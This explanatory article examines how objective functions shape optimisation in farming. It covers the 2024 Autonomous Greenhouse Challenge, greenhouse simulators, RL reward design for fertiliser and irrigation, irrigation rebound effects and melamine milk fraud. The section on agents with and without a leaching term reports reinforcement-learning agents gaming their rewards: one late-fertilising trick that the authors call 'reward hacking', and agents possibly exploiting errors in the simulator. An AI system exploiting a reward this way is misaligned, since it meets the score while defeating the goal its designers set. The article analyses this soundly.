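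Lighting and heating a square metre costs about the same regardless of how many pots it holds. Once each pot reaches the 150 g cap, an algorithm can increase income only by fitting in more pots, harvesting sooner or improving the dry matter. The table shows what the teams did. Its income and cost columns are calculated from the rounded published figures, so they may be off by a cent.

| Team | Pots per m² | Days | Ripe fruit per pot | Income per m² per day | Cost per m² per day | Net profit per m² per day |
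|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 39.7 | 70 | 219 g | €0.60 | €0.25 | €0.34 |
| MuGrow | 33.1 | 70 | 252 g | €0.52 | €0.35 | €0.18 |
| Trigger | 33.4 | 80 | 268 g | €0.44 | €0.30 | €0.13 |
| Organisers | 25.3 | 74 | 275 g | €0.36 | €0.23 | €0.13 |
| Agrifusion | 25.0 | 78 | 258 g | €0.35 | €0.23 | €0.12 |
| Tomatonuts | 23.0 | 80 | 283 g | €0.30 | €0.26 | €0.04 |

IDEAS grew the least fruit per pot but made the most money, while Tomatonuts grew the most fruit and made the least. Fruit above a cap of 150 g per pot earned nothing, and every team exceeded the cap, IDEAS by 69 g and Tomatonuts by 133 g.

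All the crops started at 56 pots per square metre. Growers normally move pots apart once the leaves of neighbouring plants overlap, but IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China, kept its plants packed together until very late. With the organisers' spacing and everything else unchanged, IDEAS would have made about €0.13, the same as the organisers. IDEAS also finished ahead of MuGrow because MuGrow used far more lamp light. MuGrow's higher costs account for more of the gap between the two teams than its lower income does.

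Crowding also made the plants stretch as they competed for light, and by the time IDEAS asked for more space on 20 October, they were so tangled that staff struggled to separate them. Maree and colleagues report yellow lower leaves in several compartments, and thin stems that made plants unstable and hard to move. Near the end, many plants in the other compartments became top-heavy and sagged, while those in the IDEAS compartment held one another up.

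Maree and colleagues write that these problems mattered little in the contest because they "were not part of the cultivation objective", but might matter to a commercial grower. The trade outlet HortiDaily similarly reports in *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* that the crop no longer looked attractive by harvest, "but that was not the goal." People buy this plant for its looks, so the loss of attractiveness is a clear side effect on a variable that the objective omitted.

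### A gap in the rules or a better way to grow?

IDEAS followed the rules, which listed plant density among the controls and allowed teams to keep the starting density throughout. The teams kept their code private, so outsiders can't tell whether the algorithm or its developers found the advantage of crowding.

In WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Stef Maree says that growers usually space plants out to give every leaf enough light and keep the plants in good shape, but that this turns out to be unnecessary for a good yield. The harvest supports this. The IDEAS crop would yield 45 kg per square metre if repeated all year, compared with 35 kg for the organisers' crop and about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in lit greenhouses. These annual figures assume that each new crop starts the day the last one ends and does as well as the autumn one.

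Julian Godding, who worked on the MuGrow system, is less impressed. In Vertical Farm Daily's *Biofeedback is the future of autonomous greenhouse cultivation*, he says that dense planting "worked well for the challenge", whereas MuGrow designed its system for commercial greenhouses. His employer, Gardin, sells the plant sensors that MuGrow used, so his view isn't neutral. But MuGrow's crop would have yielded 44 kg a year, almost as much as the winner's, while making about half the profit.

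The 150 g cap explains much of that difference. If every gram of ripe fruit had earned as much as the first 150 g did on average, IDEAS would have made about €0.82 and MuGrow about €0.77. A cap makes sense for potted plants, since a customer buying one plant won't pay in proportion to its fruit, but it makes little sense for a grower selling tomatoes by the kilogram. The winner's large lead depended on combining this cap with a price based only on fruit. In a real ornamental market, tangled plants with yellow leaves would probably have sold for less.

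The objective also left out the cost of labour, harvesting and transport. Each change of spacing cost €1.50 per square metre per year, so leaving the plants crowded saved money, while the extra work of untangling them cost the team nothing. Dense planting still seems better for growing fruit, at least compared with 25 pots per square metre, but the near-doubling of profit over the runner-up is much weaker evidence of a better growing system.

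### Pests and the risk of losing a crop

Dense foliage can also make pest outbreaks more likely. HortiDaily reports that Agrifusion kept its density to 25 pots per square metre for this reason, and its captain later said the team would have gone higher had it known how well measures such as sticky traps worked. The profit formula didn't include pest risk, so guarding against it reduced Agrifusion's profit. At the density IDEAS used, with the same price and costs, Agrifusion would have made about €0.32 instead of €0.12.

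The organisers scored pest control separately. Teams earned bonus points for their weekly choice of predatory insects and other biological controls, and these points helped Agrifusion finish second overall. People inspected the plants and made these decisions, so the greenhouse algorithms never had to trade off crop density against the risk of an outbreak. In the 2018 contest, the university handled crop protection itself.

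A single crop can't show how often a risky strategy fails. If IDEAS had lost its whole crop after paying for it, it would have lost about €0.67 per square metre per day. On these figures, its strategy earns more than the organisers' on average as long as crowding adds less than about a one-in-five chance of total loss. That wide margin is a point in favour of dense planting. However, a grower who needs an income every season may not accept even a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole crop, while a contestant trying to win might.

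### Why every team harvested too late

After the contest, Maree and colleagues calculated the most profitable harvest date for each compartment. Every team had harvested 5 to 11 days too late. Harvesting on the best date would have raised profit by 17% for IDEAS and 50% for MuGrow.

The formula penalised early harvesting much more than late harvesting. For IDEAS, each extra day near harvest reduced daily profit by about one cent per square metre, because the same income was spread over more days. Harvesting with less than a third of the fruit ripe would have reduced daily profit by about €1.02 per square metre. Waiting another day was therefore worthwhile if it removed even a 1% chance of harvesting too early. Maree and colleagues suggest that some teams may have delayed harvest on purpose for this reason.

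This can't be the whole explanation, because at least 76% of the fruit in every compartment was ripe by harvest, far above the one-third minimum. Fruit weight also affected the price, and the overhead cameras couldn't see much of the fruit on the lower part of the plants. Waiting is reasonable when the images don't show whether a pot has 120 g or 180 g of ripe fruit. The best dates were also easier to find afterwards, using fruit measurements that the algorithms never received.

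The algorithms alone would have harvested two compartments even later. Trigger manually set an earlier harvest date because its vision software had trouble with the reds in the camera images. Tomatonuts moved its date about ten days earlier because it feared whitefly damage, although the university's experts saw no serious risk. A better ripeness sensor would probably have helped more than a different optimiser.

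### Cucumbers, cherry tomatoes and lettuce

The contest's objective and the winning strategy both changed between editions. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues describe the first contest in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Teams grew cucumbers from August to December 2018, and net profit counted for 50% of the score, sustainability for 20%, and a jury's view of the algorithm for 30%. The winner, Sonoma, based its strategy on using as much lamp light as possible. Elings, Righini and colleagues note in *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (2020) that this strategy gave the highest yield but used some resources less efficiently.

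Sonoma made 17% more profit than a group of experienced Dutch growers, with 6% more top-grade fruit. It was the only one of the five teams to beat them. In this edition, every compartment had the same lamps, and the profit calculation left out equipment costs, including the lamps themselves.

*Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of nearly six months in which all five teams using algorithms made more profit than the growers. The winning team, AuTomatoes, made a net profit of €6.86 per square metre, while the growers made €3.10. AuTomatoes used an average amount of lamp light and saved mainly on heating. It used 12.9 megajoules per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with the growers' 33.0, partly because it tolerated humid air and opened the windows less.

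Unlike the 2024 formula, the 2020 contest charged teams for labour by the stem, at €0.0085 per stem per day, so a denser crop cost more. Near the end of the season the growers doubled their density to eight stems per square metre, which raised their yield but gave them the highest labour bill and reduced their profit.

These wins over human growers are encouraging, but each team had only one compartment, so luck and small differences between compartments may have affected the results. The 2020 teams also kept people involved in decisions, so that edition compared growers using algorithms with growers working without them. The 2024 edition can't show how software compares with a human grower, because the organisers ran the comparison compartment with their own algorithm.

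The 2022 edition of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge moved closer to full automation. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes two lettuce crops grown to maximise net profit. The winning US team used no LED lamps and saved on heat and carbon dioxide, according to HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

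Winning strategies ranged from using as much lamp light as possible to using none. The crops and seasons differed, but electricity prices probably mattered too. Daytime electricity cost €0.08 per kilowatt-hour in the 2020 contest and €0.30 in 2024. A lighting plan that is sensible at €0.08 can lose money at €0.30, so an algorithm needs current prices as much as a good model of the crop.

### Where the simulator and the greenhouse differ

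Teams can't practise on hundreds of real crops, so they develop their algorithms largely in simulators. In 2018 the organisers gave them artificial data from a model of the greenhouse climate combined with a model of cucumber growth. Elings and colleagues later ran the same models with the settings each team had actually used. The models predicted a yield of 34.5 kg per square metre for the human growers, close to the real yield of 34.6 kg, but they overestimated the yields of all four algorithm-run crops in the analysis by 5–8%. Sonoma's predicted yield was 41.1 kg, and its real yield was 38.7 kg.

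Four crops are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason for one. An algorithm that searches a simulator for the best settings will tend to find those that the simulator overrates. Ration software has the same problem when it picks ingredients whose nutrient content the mill has overestimated. The cucumber simulator also assumed enough water and nutrients and no pests or diseases, so it left out some of the ways a strategy might fail.

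Dwarf tomatoes were harder still. WUR's *Participants Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge use new crop model* explains that no growth model existed for them, so researchers built one from models of other crops and a trial in the university's greenhouses. In the qualifying round, the organisers tested the algorithms on a second, slightly different simulator to discourage teams from fitting them too closely to the first. This precaution is useful, but it can't reveal errors that both simulators share. HortiDaily reports that Tomatonuts, which came last, acknowledged a large difference between simulation and the real greenhouse.

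Some failures came from equipment that a crop model wouldn't normally include. Trigger decided when to water by weighing pots on a scale. The number of pots on the scale had to change as staff spaced out the plants, and despite written instructions, this disrupted the algorithm so badly that it stopped watering and the organisers had to step in to save the crop. MuGrow restricted its lighting algorithm as a safeguard against mistakes, but the restriction kept the lamps on when other signals suggested that the plants didn't need the light.

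Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, tested GreenLight, a widely available simulator, by replaying the recorded settings from four compartments in the 2020 contest and comparing the simulated climate with the real one. Adjusting the simulator to fit the greenhouses reduced its average carbon dioxide error by 563 parts per million (ppm). Most of that reduction came from the winner's compartment, where the error fell by 1,759 ppm, compared with 63 to 113 ppm in the others. Real levels were mostly between 400 and 900 ppm, so the unadjusted simulator was badly wrong about carbon dioxide in the most profitable compartment. Each check covered only about a day and a half, and the adjustment increased the temperature error in the winner's compartment by 0.8°C.

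Bie and colleagues work on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers also apply this method to irrigation and fertiliser in field crops. Bie and colleagues warn that a single profit-like score does not show how the program earns its reward. A small gain might come from healthier plants, a shortcut in using the screens or a spell of good weather. They therefore record separate scores for temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, light, screens and use of equipment. These scores could help a grower spot odd behaviour before trying the program on real plants, but Bie and colleagues have not shown that using them improves yields.

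Other researchers are changing the objective itself. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) simulates 40 days of crop growth and tracks violations of climate limits separately from the economic reward. In methods of this type, the program raises the penalty for violations when they are too frequent and lowers it otherwise, so the penalty works much like a shadow price in ration software. Such limits protect plants from heat or damp, but they wouldn't have stopped IDEAS from crowding its pots.

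Controllers that plan only a short way ahead include the cost of today's heating but not the value of the fruit it will produce weeks later. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this by using a trained program to supply the longer-term economic value to a controller that plans one hour ahead. Each test covered a single simulated day to keep the computing time manageable. The stretched stems and tangled plants in the 2024 contest took weeks to develop, so one-day tests would miss such side effects.

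## Fertiliser and irrigation models, and costs that leave the farm

A greenhouse grower pays for wasted heat through the energy bill, but a farmer who spreads too much nitrogen on an open field pays only for the fertiliser, not for the damage it does elsewhere. Rain washes some of the surplus below the roots as nitrate, which feeds algae in lakes and rivers and which water companies may have to remove from drinking water. Economists call such costs *externalities* because they fall on people outside the farm that causes them. Irrigation has externalities too, for example when one farm's pumping lowers the water under its neighbours' wells.

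### From yield goals to profit-maximising rates

For decades, many American advisers based a maize farmer's nitrogen rate on the yield the farmer hoped for. A common rule was 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel, or about 21 kg per tonne of grain, minus credits for manure or a previous soybean crop. A goal of 10 tonnes per hectare called for about 214 kg of nitrogen before credits, and raising the goal to 11 tonnes added another 21 kg.

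The yield-goal rule ignores prices. It also assumes that high-yielding fields need more fertiliser, but trials often found little connection between a site's yield and its best nitrogen rate, partly because good soil supplies a lot of nitrogen itself. From the mid-2000s, several Midwestern states replaced yield goals with rates based on trial results and prices.

Arya and Lin (2025), in *Nonlinear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture*, give the usual form of the newer objective:

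profit = (grain price × yield at rate x) − (nitrogen price × x)

Yield rises with the amount of nitrogen applied, but by less and less, so the best rate is the one at which the last kilogram produces just enough grain to pay for itself. To find that rate, agronomists fit a curve to trial data, which can take several shapes. A Mitscherlich curve keeps rising ever more slowly, while a quadratic plateau follows a parabola and then goes flat. Cerrato and Blackmer (1990), in *Comparison of Models for Describing Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Fertilizer*, fitted different curves to the same Iowa trials and got average best rates from 128 to 379 kg per hectare.

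Arya and Lin propose algorithms that refine the curve from season to season, sometimes by trying a rate whose effect is uncertain. They score each algorithm by the profit it loses compared with always using the best rate. This score penalises surplus nitrogen only for what the farm spent on it, though the same method would work with a different reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a field yields 6,000 + 40x − 0.1x² kg of grain per hectare, where x is the kilograms of nitrogen applied per hectare. Grain sells for €0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen costs €1.20 a kilogram. Suppose also that each kilogram of nitrogen causes €1 of damage outside the farm.

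| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Farm profit after nitrogen (€/ha) | Outside damage (€/ha) | Profit minus damage (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9,360 | 1,728.00 | 120 | 1,608.00 |
| 145 | 9,698 | 1,765.50 | 145 | 1,620.50 |
| 170 | 9,910 | 1,778.00 | 170 | 1,608.00 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1,760.00 | 200 | 1,560.00 |

At a nitrogen rate of x kg, one more kilogram adds 40 − 0.2x kg of grain. Yield peaks at 200 kg of nitrogen, where this gain reaches zero. The farm's profit peaks at 170 kg, where the gain is 6 kg of grain, just enough to pay for the extra kilogram of nitrogen (€1.20 ÷ €0.20 per kg of grain). Counting the damage off the farm raises the cost of a kilogram of nitrogen to €2.20, or 11 kg of grain, and lowers the best rate to 145 kg.

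Cutting nitrogen from 170 to 145 kg costs the farm €12.50 per hectare and avoids €25 of damage. A farm that maximises profit has no reason to make that cut, though it does have a reason to stop at 170 kg instead of 200. The price of nitrogen therefore limits pollution to some extent, much as the price of protein does in ration software. This protection weakens when fertiliser gets cheaper or grain gets more expensive.

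### Why extra nitrogen is cheap insurance

Profit changes very little near its peak. A farmer who applies 200 kg instead of 170 loses €18, about 1% of profit, and would struggle to notice the loss among the effects of weather, pests and prices. The extra 30 kg also causes €30 of damage to the neighbours.

In this example, applying 30 kg too little costs the same €18, so a flat curve alone doesn't explain why farmers would err on the high side. They have a stronger reason if yield rises steeply until the crop has enough nitrogen and then levels off. Suppose each kilogram of nitrogen adds 20 kg of grain, worth €4, up to a need that varies from year to year. Each kilogram below that need then loses the farmer €2.80, and each kilogram above it wastes €1.20. The most profitable rate covers the crop's need in 2.80 ÷ (2.80 + 1.20) = 70% of years. If the need is equally likely to be anywhere between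 120 and 220 kg, that rate is 190 kg, which is 20 kg above the average need.

Applying 190 kg earns the farmer in this case the most over many years, so the choice isn't careless. Charging the farm €1 for every kilogram applied would lower the most profitable rate to 165 kg. A better forecast of each year's need would also reduce the surplus, because the farmer would have less to insure against.

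### How much nitrate leaves real fields

In *Nitrate Loss in Subsurface Drainage as Affected by Nitrogen Fertilizer Rate* (2001), Jaynes, Colvin and colleagues measured nitrate in the drainage pipes of an Iowa field from 1996 to 1999. The field alternated between maize and soybeans, and only the maize received fertiliser.

| Nitrogen on maize in 1996 and 1998 (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost in drainage (kg/ha) |
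|---|---|
| 67 and 57 | 29 |
| 135 and 114 | 35 |
| 202 and 172 | 48 |

Leaching was significantly higher only at the highest rate. Even at the lowest rate, 29 kg leached, because microbes release nitrate from the soil's organic matter whether or not anyone adds fertiliser. In maize years, nitrate in the water exceeded the American drinking-water limit at all three rates. The most profitable rates were in the middle of the range, but at those rates the crops removed more nitrogen than the farm put back. Cutting fertiliser further would have reduced leaching somewhat while depleting the soil.

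Iowa's official nutrient strategy, published in 2013, estimates that moving to the profit-maximising fertiliser rate cuts nitrate loss by only about 10%, while a winter cover crop of rye cuts it by about 31%. A model that chooses only the fertiliser rate can't recommend a cover crop, so it misses the larger reduction.

### Does variable-rate spreading use less nitrogen?

Variable-rate spreaders adjust the fertiliser dose as they cross a field, using a map or a sensor that measures crop colour. Whether this reduces total fertiliser use depends on how the field varies and how much the farmer applied before.

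If the first kilogram of nitrogen in the worked example instead adds 50 kg of grain on one half of the field and 30 kg on the other, the best rates are 220 and 120 kg. Their average is 170 kg, the same as the best uniform rate, so the spreader redistributes nitrogen without reducing the total. Profit rises by €50 per hectare before equipment costs. If the first kilogram adds 42 kg of grain on one half and 38 kg on the other, the gain is only €2 per hectare.

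Moving nitrogen away from the poorer half can still reduce leaching. The uniform rate gave that half 50 kg more than its most profitable rate, and the Iowa measurements suggest that losses rise fastest at high rates.

Total nitrogen use often falls in trials. *Sensor-Based Nitrogen Applications Out-Performed Producer-Chosen Rates for Corn in On-Farm Demonstrations* (Scharf, Shannon and colleagues, 2011) compared sensor-based rates with farmers' own rates at 55 sites in Missouri. Per hectare, the sensor-based rates used 16 kg less nitrogen and raised profit by $42, with no loss of yield. This is good evidence that they worked better than the rates those farmers had chosen. It doesn't show how much of the saving required a variable rate, because a farmer who had been applying too much everywhere could have saved nitrogen by lowering the rate uniformly.

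### What crop-management agents earn rewards for

Researchers train reinforcement-learning programs, called agents, to manage crops in open fields as well as greenhouses. The agent chooses how much fertiliser or water to apply each day or week, and a crop simulator calculates the effect on the soil and plants.

An early version, *CropGym* (2021), rewarded grain and subtracted a penalty for fertiliser. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (2022) added penalties for nitrate leaching and for applying more than a threshold amount in total. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, put irrigation and leaching into one formula:

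reward = w₁Y − w₂N − w₃W − w₄L

Y is the yield, which counts only at harvest. N, W and L are the day's nitrogen, irrigation water and leached nitrate. The profit-only version weights Y, N, W and L at 0.158, 0.79, 1.1 and 0. The version that includes leaching uses 0.2, 1, 1 and 5, so a kilogram of leached nitrogen cancels out 25 kg of grain.

Many later rewards leave leaching out. Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, define profit as

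(Y − 3.5N − 5.5P − 2.25K − 0.05W) ÷ a reference yield

where P and K are phosphorus and potassium. They have a separate water objective, which penalises irrigation lightly up to 500 mm and much more heavily above that, and a nutrient objective, which penalises over-application and leaving too much or too little in the soil. Xu and He (2025), in *NDRL*, reward cotton yield, with bonuses and penalties for matching water and nitrogen to signs of stress in the crop. They subtract 5,370 points if the season's total reaches 537 mm of water or 250 kg of nitrogen.

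Two Dutch papers use winter wheat. *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares four reward functions. *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) penalises the agent for measuring the crop.

The price of nitrogen varies widely among these rewards. The table converts each price into kilograms of grain and shows the nitrogen rate it would produce in the worked example.

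| Reward | Grain charged per kg of nitrogen | Leaching term | Best rate in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baja and colleagues, profit | 1.1 kg | No | 194 kg |
| *To Measure or Not* | 2 kg | No | 190 kg |
| Gui and colleagues, profit | 3.5 kg | No | 183 kg |
| Tao and colleagues, profit | 5 kg | No | 175 kg |
| Baja and colleagues, *CropGym* type | 10 kg | No | 150 kg |

The lowest nitrogen price, about €0.20 per kilogram, may be a mistake. Baja and colleagues base it on a price of €20.49 for 100 kg of fertiliser, but a common Dutch fertiliser is only about 27% nitrogen. If €20.49 was the price of that product, the nitrogen in it cost nearly four times as much as the figure they use.

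### What agents did with and without a leaching term

Tao and colleagues trained agents on simulated maize in Florida and compared them with the local production guide.

| | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Nitrogen leached (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Agent: profit only | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Agent: with leaching term | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |
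| Agent: nitrogen at double price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Agent: nitrogen free | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |

The profit agent cut leaching by 83%, although its reward didn't include leaching, because it saved money by using less nitrogen and less of the water that washes nitrate down. Adding a leaching term to the reward brought no further improvement. The profit agent scored slightly higher on the reward that included leaching than the agent trained with that reward, so the second agent hadn't found the best policy for its own objective.

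When nitrogen was free, the agent applied nearly 20 tonnes per hectare, about 100 times as much as the profit agent, and produced only 13 kg more grain. The largest possible dose was 160 kg a day, so the agent must have spread fertiliser on at least 125 days. No farm would do this, and a real crop wouldn't survive it. But the run shows that the price of nitrogen was the only part of the profit reward that limited leaching.

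The comparison with the production guide makes the agents look better than they are. They trained and were scored on weather from a single year, 1982, so they could learn when the rain would fall. They could also see the simulator's daily leaching figure, which farmers can't readily measure. When Tao and colleagues tried to train agents on only the information a farmer could get, every agent learned to apply nothing. They solved this by training a second agent to use that limited information to copy the decisions of an agent that could see the simulator's extra data.

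Baja and colleagues ran a harder test, training on randomly generated weather and scoring on 39 years of real Dutch weather. Their new reward targets *nitrogen use efficiency*, the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen that went in. It gives a full score for an efficiency of 0.5 to 0.9 and a surplus (nitrogen in minus nitrogen in the grain) of 0 to 40 kg. Yield earns extra reward only when both are in range. The table shows the median results.

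| | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 45 | 1,490 |
| Agent: profit | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 46 | 1,490 |
| Agent: *CropGym* type | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 48 | 1,460 |
| Agent: with leaching term | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 35 | 1,390 |
| Agent: efficiency | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 43 | 1,440 |

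The profit agent used 70 kg more nitrogen than standard practice and earned no more, as expected with a flat profit curve and very cheap nitrogen. This time the leaching term cut losses by about 10 kg compared with standard practice, at a cost of about €100 in profit. It also made the agent apply less nitrogen than the harvest removed. This depletes the soil if it continues, and the reward did not include soil fertility.

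The efficiency agent halved the surplus with little or no loss of profit, but it didn't significantly reduce nitrogen losses. In 10 of the 39 years its efficiency was above 0.9, a level that puts the soil at risk of depletion. Surplus is an imperfect proxy for pollution because some of the nitrogen ends up in straw and leaves. Soil type matters more, since 220 kg applied on the standard schedule led to a simulated loss of 0.8 kg on clay and 101 kg on sand. A single charge per kilogram of fertiliser, like the €1 in the worked example, would be far too high for the clay field and perhaps too low for the sandy one.

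Early versions of the efficiency agent held back nitrogen for most of the season, which kept efficiency high, and then fertilised just before harvest. Baja and colleagues call this "reward hacking". They stopped it by penalising more than four applications a season and any application before emergence or after flowering.

Some researchers have also accounted for other pollutants. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions* reports that agents can reduce emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil releases, without lowering yields. The emissions model is based on limited field data, so the agents may be exploiting its errors.

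An agent may not need retraining for every new objective. Gui and colleagues use a language model whose instructions state the objective. When trained only on yield and allowed to reason before acting, the model also improved on the profit, water and nutrient objectives. But it did badly when the researchers withheld data on soil nutrients and moisture, because it no longer had the information to determine whether the crop needed water or fertiliser.

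### Limits on nitrogen

Dutch law limits how much nitrogen farmers may apply. *To Measure or Not* models this as a cap of 200 kg per hectare over the season. All the trained agents learned to apply the full 200 kg, so the cap determined the total rather than the price of nitrogen. Similarly, the cheapest animal ration sits exactly on its nutritional limits.

Within the cap, yields depended on timing. Agents that could measure the crop for free had a median yield of 7.86 tonnes per hectare, and those that paid realistic costs for measurements got 7.46. A fixed schedule of three equal doses gave 7.30, and agents for which measuring was very expensive got 6.63. Crops that yield less generally take up less nitrogen, so farms that comply with the same cap can leach different amounts.

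A cap on surplus would be closer to the goal but harder to enforce. In their comparison, Baja and colleagues trained the profit agent with a penalty meant to keep its surplus between 0 and 40 kg, but the surplus ended at 120 kg. The part of the program that predicted violations never learned to predict them well. The timing rules worked because the agent could easily detect violations, whereas the surplus isn't known until harvest.

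*Exploring the potential for nitrogen fertilizer use mitigation* (2024) estimates that capping surpluses, recycling manure, growing green manures and recovering nitrogen from human waste could together cut global fertiliser use by 21–52%.

### Few trials outside the simulator

Nearly all this work takes place in simulators. Xu and He calibrated their simulator with two years of cotton trials, but their 4.7% gain in yield is simulated. Gui and colleagues tested only in simulation and warn against using their agents to schedule inputs without local review and field validation. *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (June 2026) describes a nitrogen agent that also learned in a simulator.

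Irrigation agents have had some field trials. Ding and Du (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, tested one on six almond trees for 15 days. The agent's reward is negative if the soil becomes too wet or too dry, and otherwise increases as the agent uses less water. At one decision a day, training in a real orchard would have taken 384 years, so they trained it in a simulator based on two months of soil measurements. Before each irrigation, the system predicts the resulting soil moisture and switches to a conventional method if the agent's choice looks unsafe.

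The agent used up to 9.52% less water than the conventional method, with no reported harm to the trees. The safety check is sensible, but it relies on the same soil model that trained the agent and could share that model's errors. Fifteen days is also too short to show the effect on the almond harvest.

*Actor–Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Intelligent Irrigation Scheduling* describes a larger trial, with 12 plots on 35 hectares of wheat and maize over four months. The reward weights water efficiency at 0.5, yield at 0.3 and energy at 0.2. The paper reports gains of 12.7% in water use efficiency and 8.3% in yield.

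### How efficient irrigation can use more water

Efficiency is a ratio, so it can improve while total water use rises. Suppose a farm pumps 100 units of water for flood irrigation. The crop uses 60, and the other 40 drain back to the aquifer or river. The farm then installs drip lines, which deliver 90% of the water to the crop.

| | Pumped | Used by the crop | Drains back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood irrigation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
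| Drip, same crop | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| Drip, same pumping | 100 | 90 | 10 |

If the farm grows the same crop, it pumps a third less, but the region has no more water than before because the crop still uses 60 units. If the farm keeps pumping 100 units and irrigates more land, the region loses another 30 units. The farm has a reason to expand, since each unit that reaches the crop now takes less pumping.

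Pfeiffer and Lin (2014), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, studied this in western Kansas, where public programmes paid farmers up to 75% of the cost of more efficient equipment. Many farmers converted their centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that rotate around a point, to nozzles that hang closer to the crop and lose less water to wind and evaporation. Pfeiffer and Lin used records from more than 20,000 fields from 1996 to 2005 to analyse how much water farmers put on each crop, separately from their decisions about what to plant and how much land to irrigate.

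Groundwater extraction rose, on average, after farmers converted to the new nozzles. Part of the increase came from a switch to crops that need more water, and farmers also left less land fallow or unirrigated. The increase is surprising because the nozzles reduce evaporation, and evaporated water doesn't drain back to the aquifer, so they could have produced a real saving. But farmers chose whether to convert, and those who already planned to irrigate more may have been more inclined to do so. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

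Grafton, Williams and colleagues argue in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (*Science*, 2018) that subsidies for efficient irrigation rarely leave more water for other users. They say governments should account for all the water entering and leaving a basin and cap what farms extract.

Lankford, Closas and colleagues (2020) responded in *A scale-based framework to understand the promises, pitfalls and paradoxes of irrigation efficiency* that the effects of efficiency differ between the field, the irrigation system and the river basin. This qualification is fair, because a farm that pumps 67 units instead of 100 saves energy and leaves more water in the stretch of river between its intake and the point where its drainage returns. Less drainage can also carry less nitrate. In Tao and colleagues' Spanish simulations, the profit agent cut irrigation from 752 to 330 mm, and leaching fell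 from 4 kg per hectare to zero.

Later evidence mostly supports the warning about total use. *The rebound effect on water extraction from subsidising irrigation infrastructure in Australia* (Wheeler, Carmody and colleagues, 2020) found that irrigators who received grants for better equipment increased their water extraction by 21–28% relative to those who didn't. Farmers chose whether to apply, so the grants may not explain the whole difference.

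Berbel, Gutiérrez-Martín and colleagues (2015), in *Literature Review on Rebound Effect of Water Saving Measures and Analysis of a Spanish Case Study*, conclude that farms can modernise their irrigation without using more water if the authorities also reduce water rights and stop the irrigated area from growing. In one district of north-western Kansas, irrigators agreed to a five-year cap on pumping from 2013. Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, estimate that the cap cut water use by 26%, mainly because farmers put less water on the same crops.

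## People who game the measurement

A cap on pumping limits water use only if the well meters are accurate, and a farmer close to the cap benefits if the meter reads low. Many farm payments and rules depend on similar readings, and some people have illegally altered them. In China, people raised the protein reading of watered-down milk, and in Colorado, farmers lowered the readings of rain gauges. Targets for antibiotic use can fail even when no one breaks the law, because a vet can lower the measured amount by prescribing a stronger drug.

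### How melamine passed as protein

Laboratories use the same nitrogen test to estimate crude protein in animal feed and in milk. In the version developed by the Danish brewer Johann Kjeldahl in the late 1800s, a technician digests a sample in strong acid, converts the nitrogen it releases into ammonia, and measures the ammonia. In the Dumas version, the technician burns the sample instead. According to Scientific American's *Protein Pretense*, nitrogen can be used to infer protein in unadulterated food because fats and carbohydrates contain no nitrogen.

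Melamine, which manufacturers use in laminates and glues, is two-thirds nitrogen. At the usual nitrogen-to-protein factor of 6.25, one gram counts as about 4.2 grams of protein. Suppose a milk-collecting station adds 100 kg of water to 1,000 kg of milk with 3.2% protein. The protein content falls to 2.9%. About three-quarters of a kilogram of melamine brings the reading back to 3.2%, and the station has 10% more milk to sell. The mixture contains about 700 mg of melamine per kilogram, slightly more than the highest level that authorities reported in liquid milk and yogurt in 2008.

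Stations had a reason to do this because buyers pay for milk according to its composition, which *Prevalence of Milk Fraud in the Chinese Market* lists among the reasons for milk fraud. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that melamine from the collecting stations ended up in infant formula and caused kidney stones and kidney failure in children. By 1 December 2008, China's health ministry had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had been hospitalized and six had died. The true number of cases was probably higher, since many children with stones had no symptoms.

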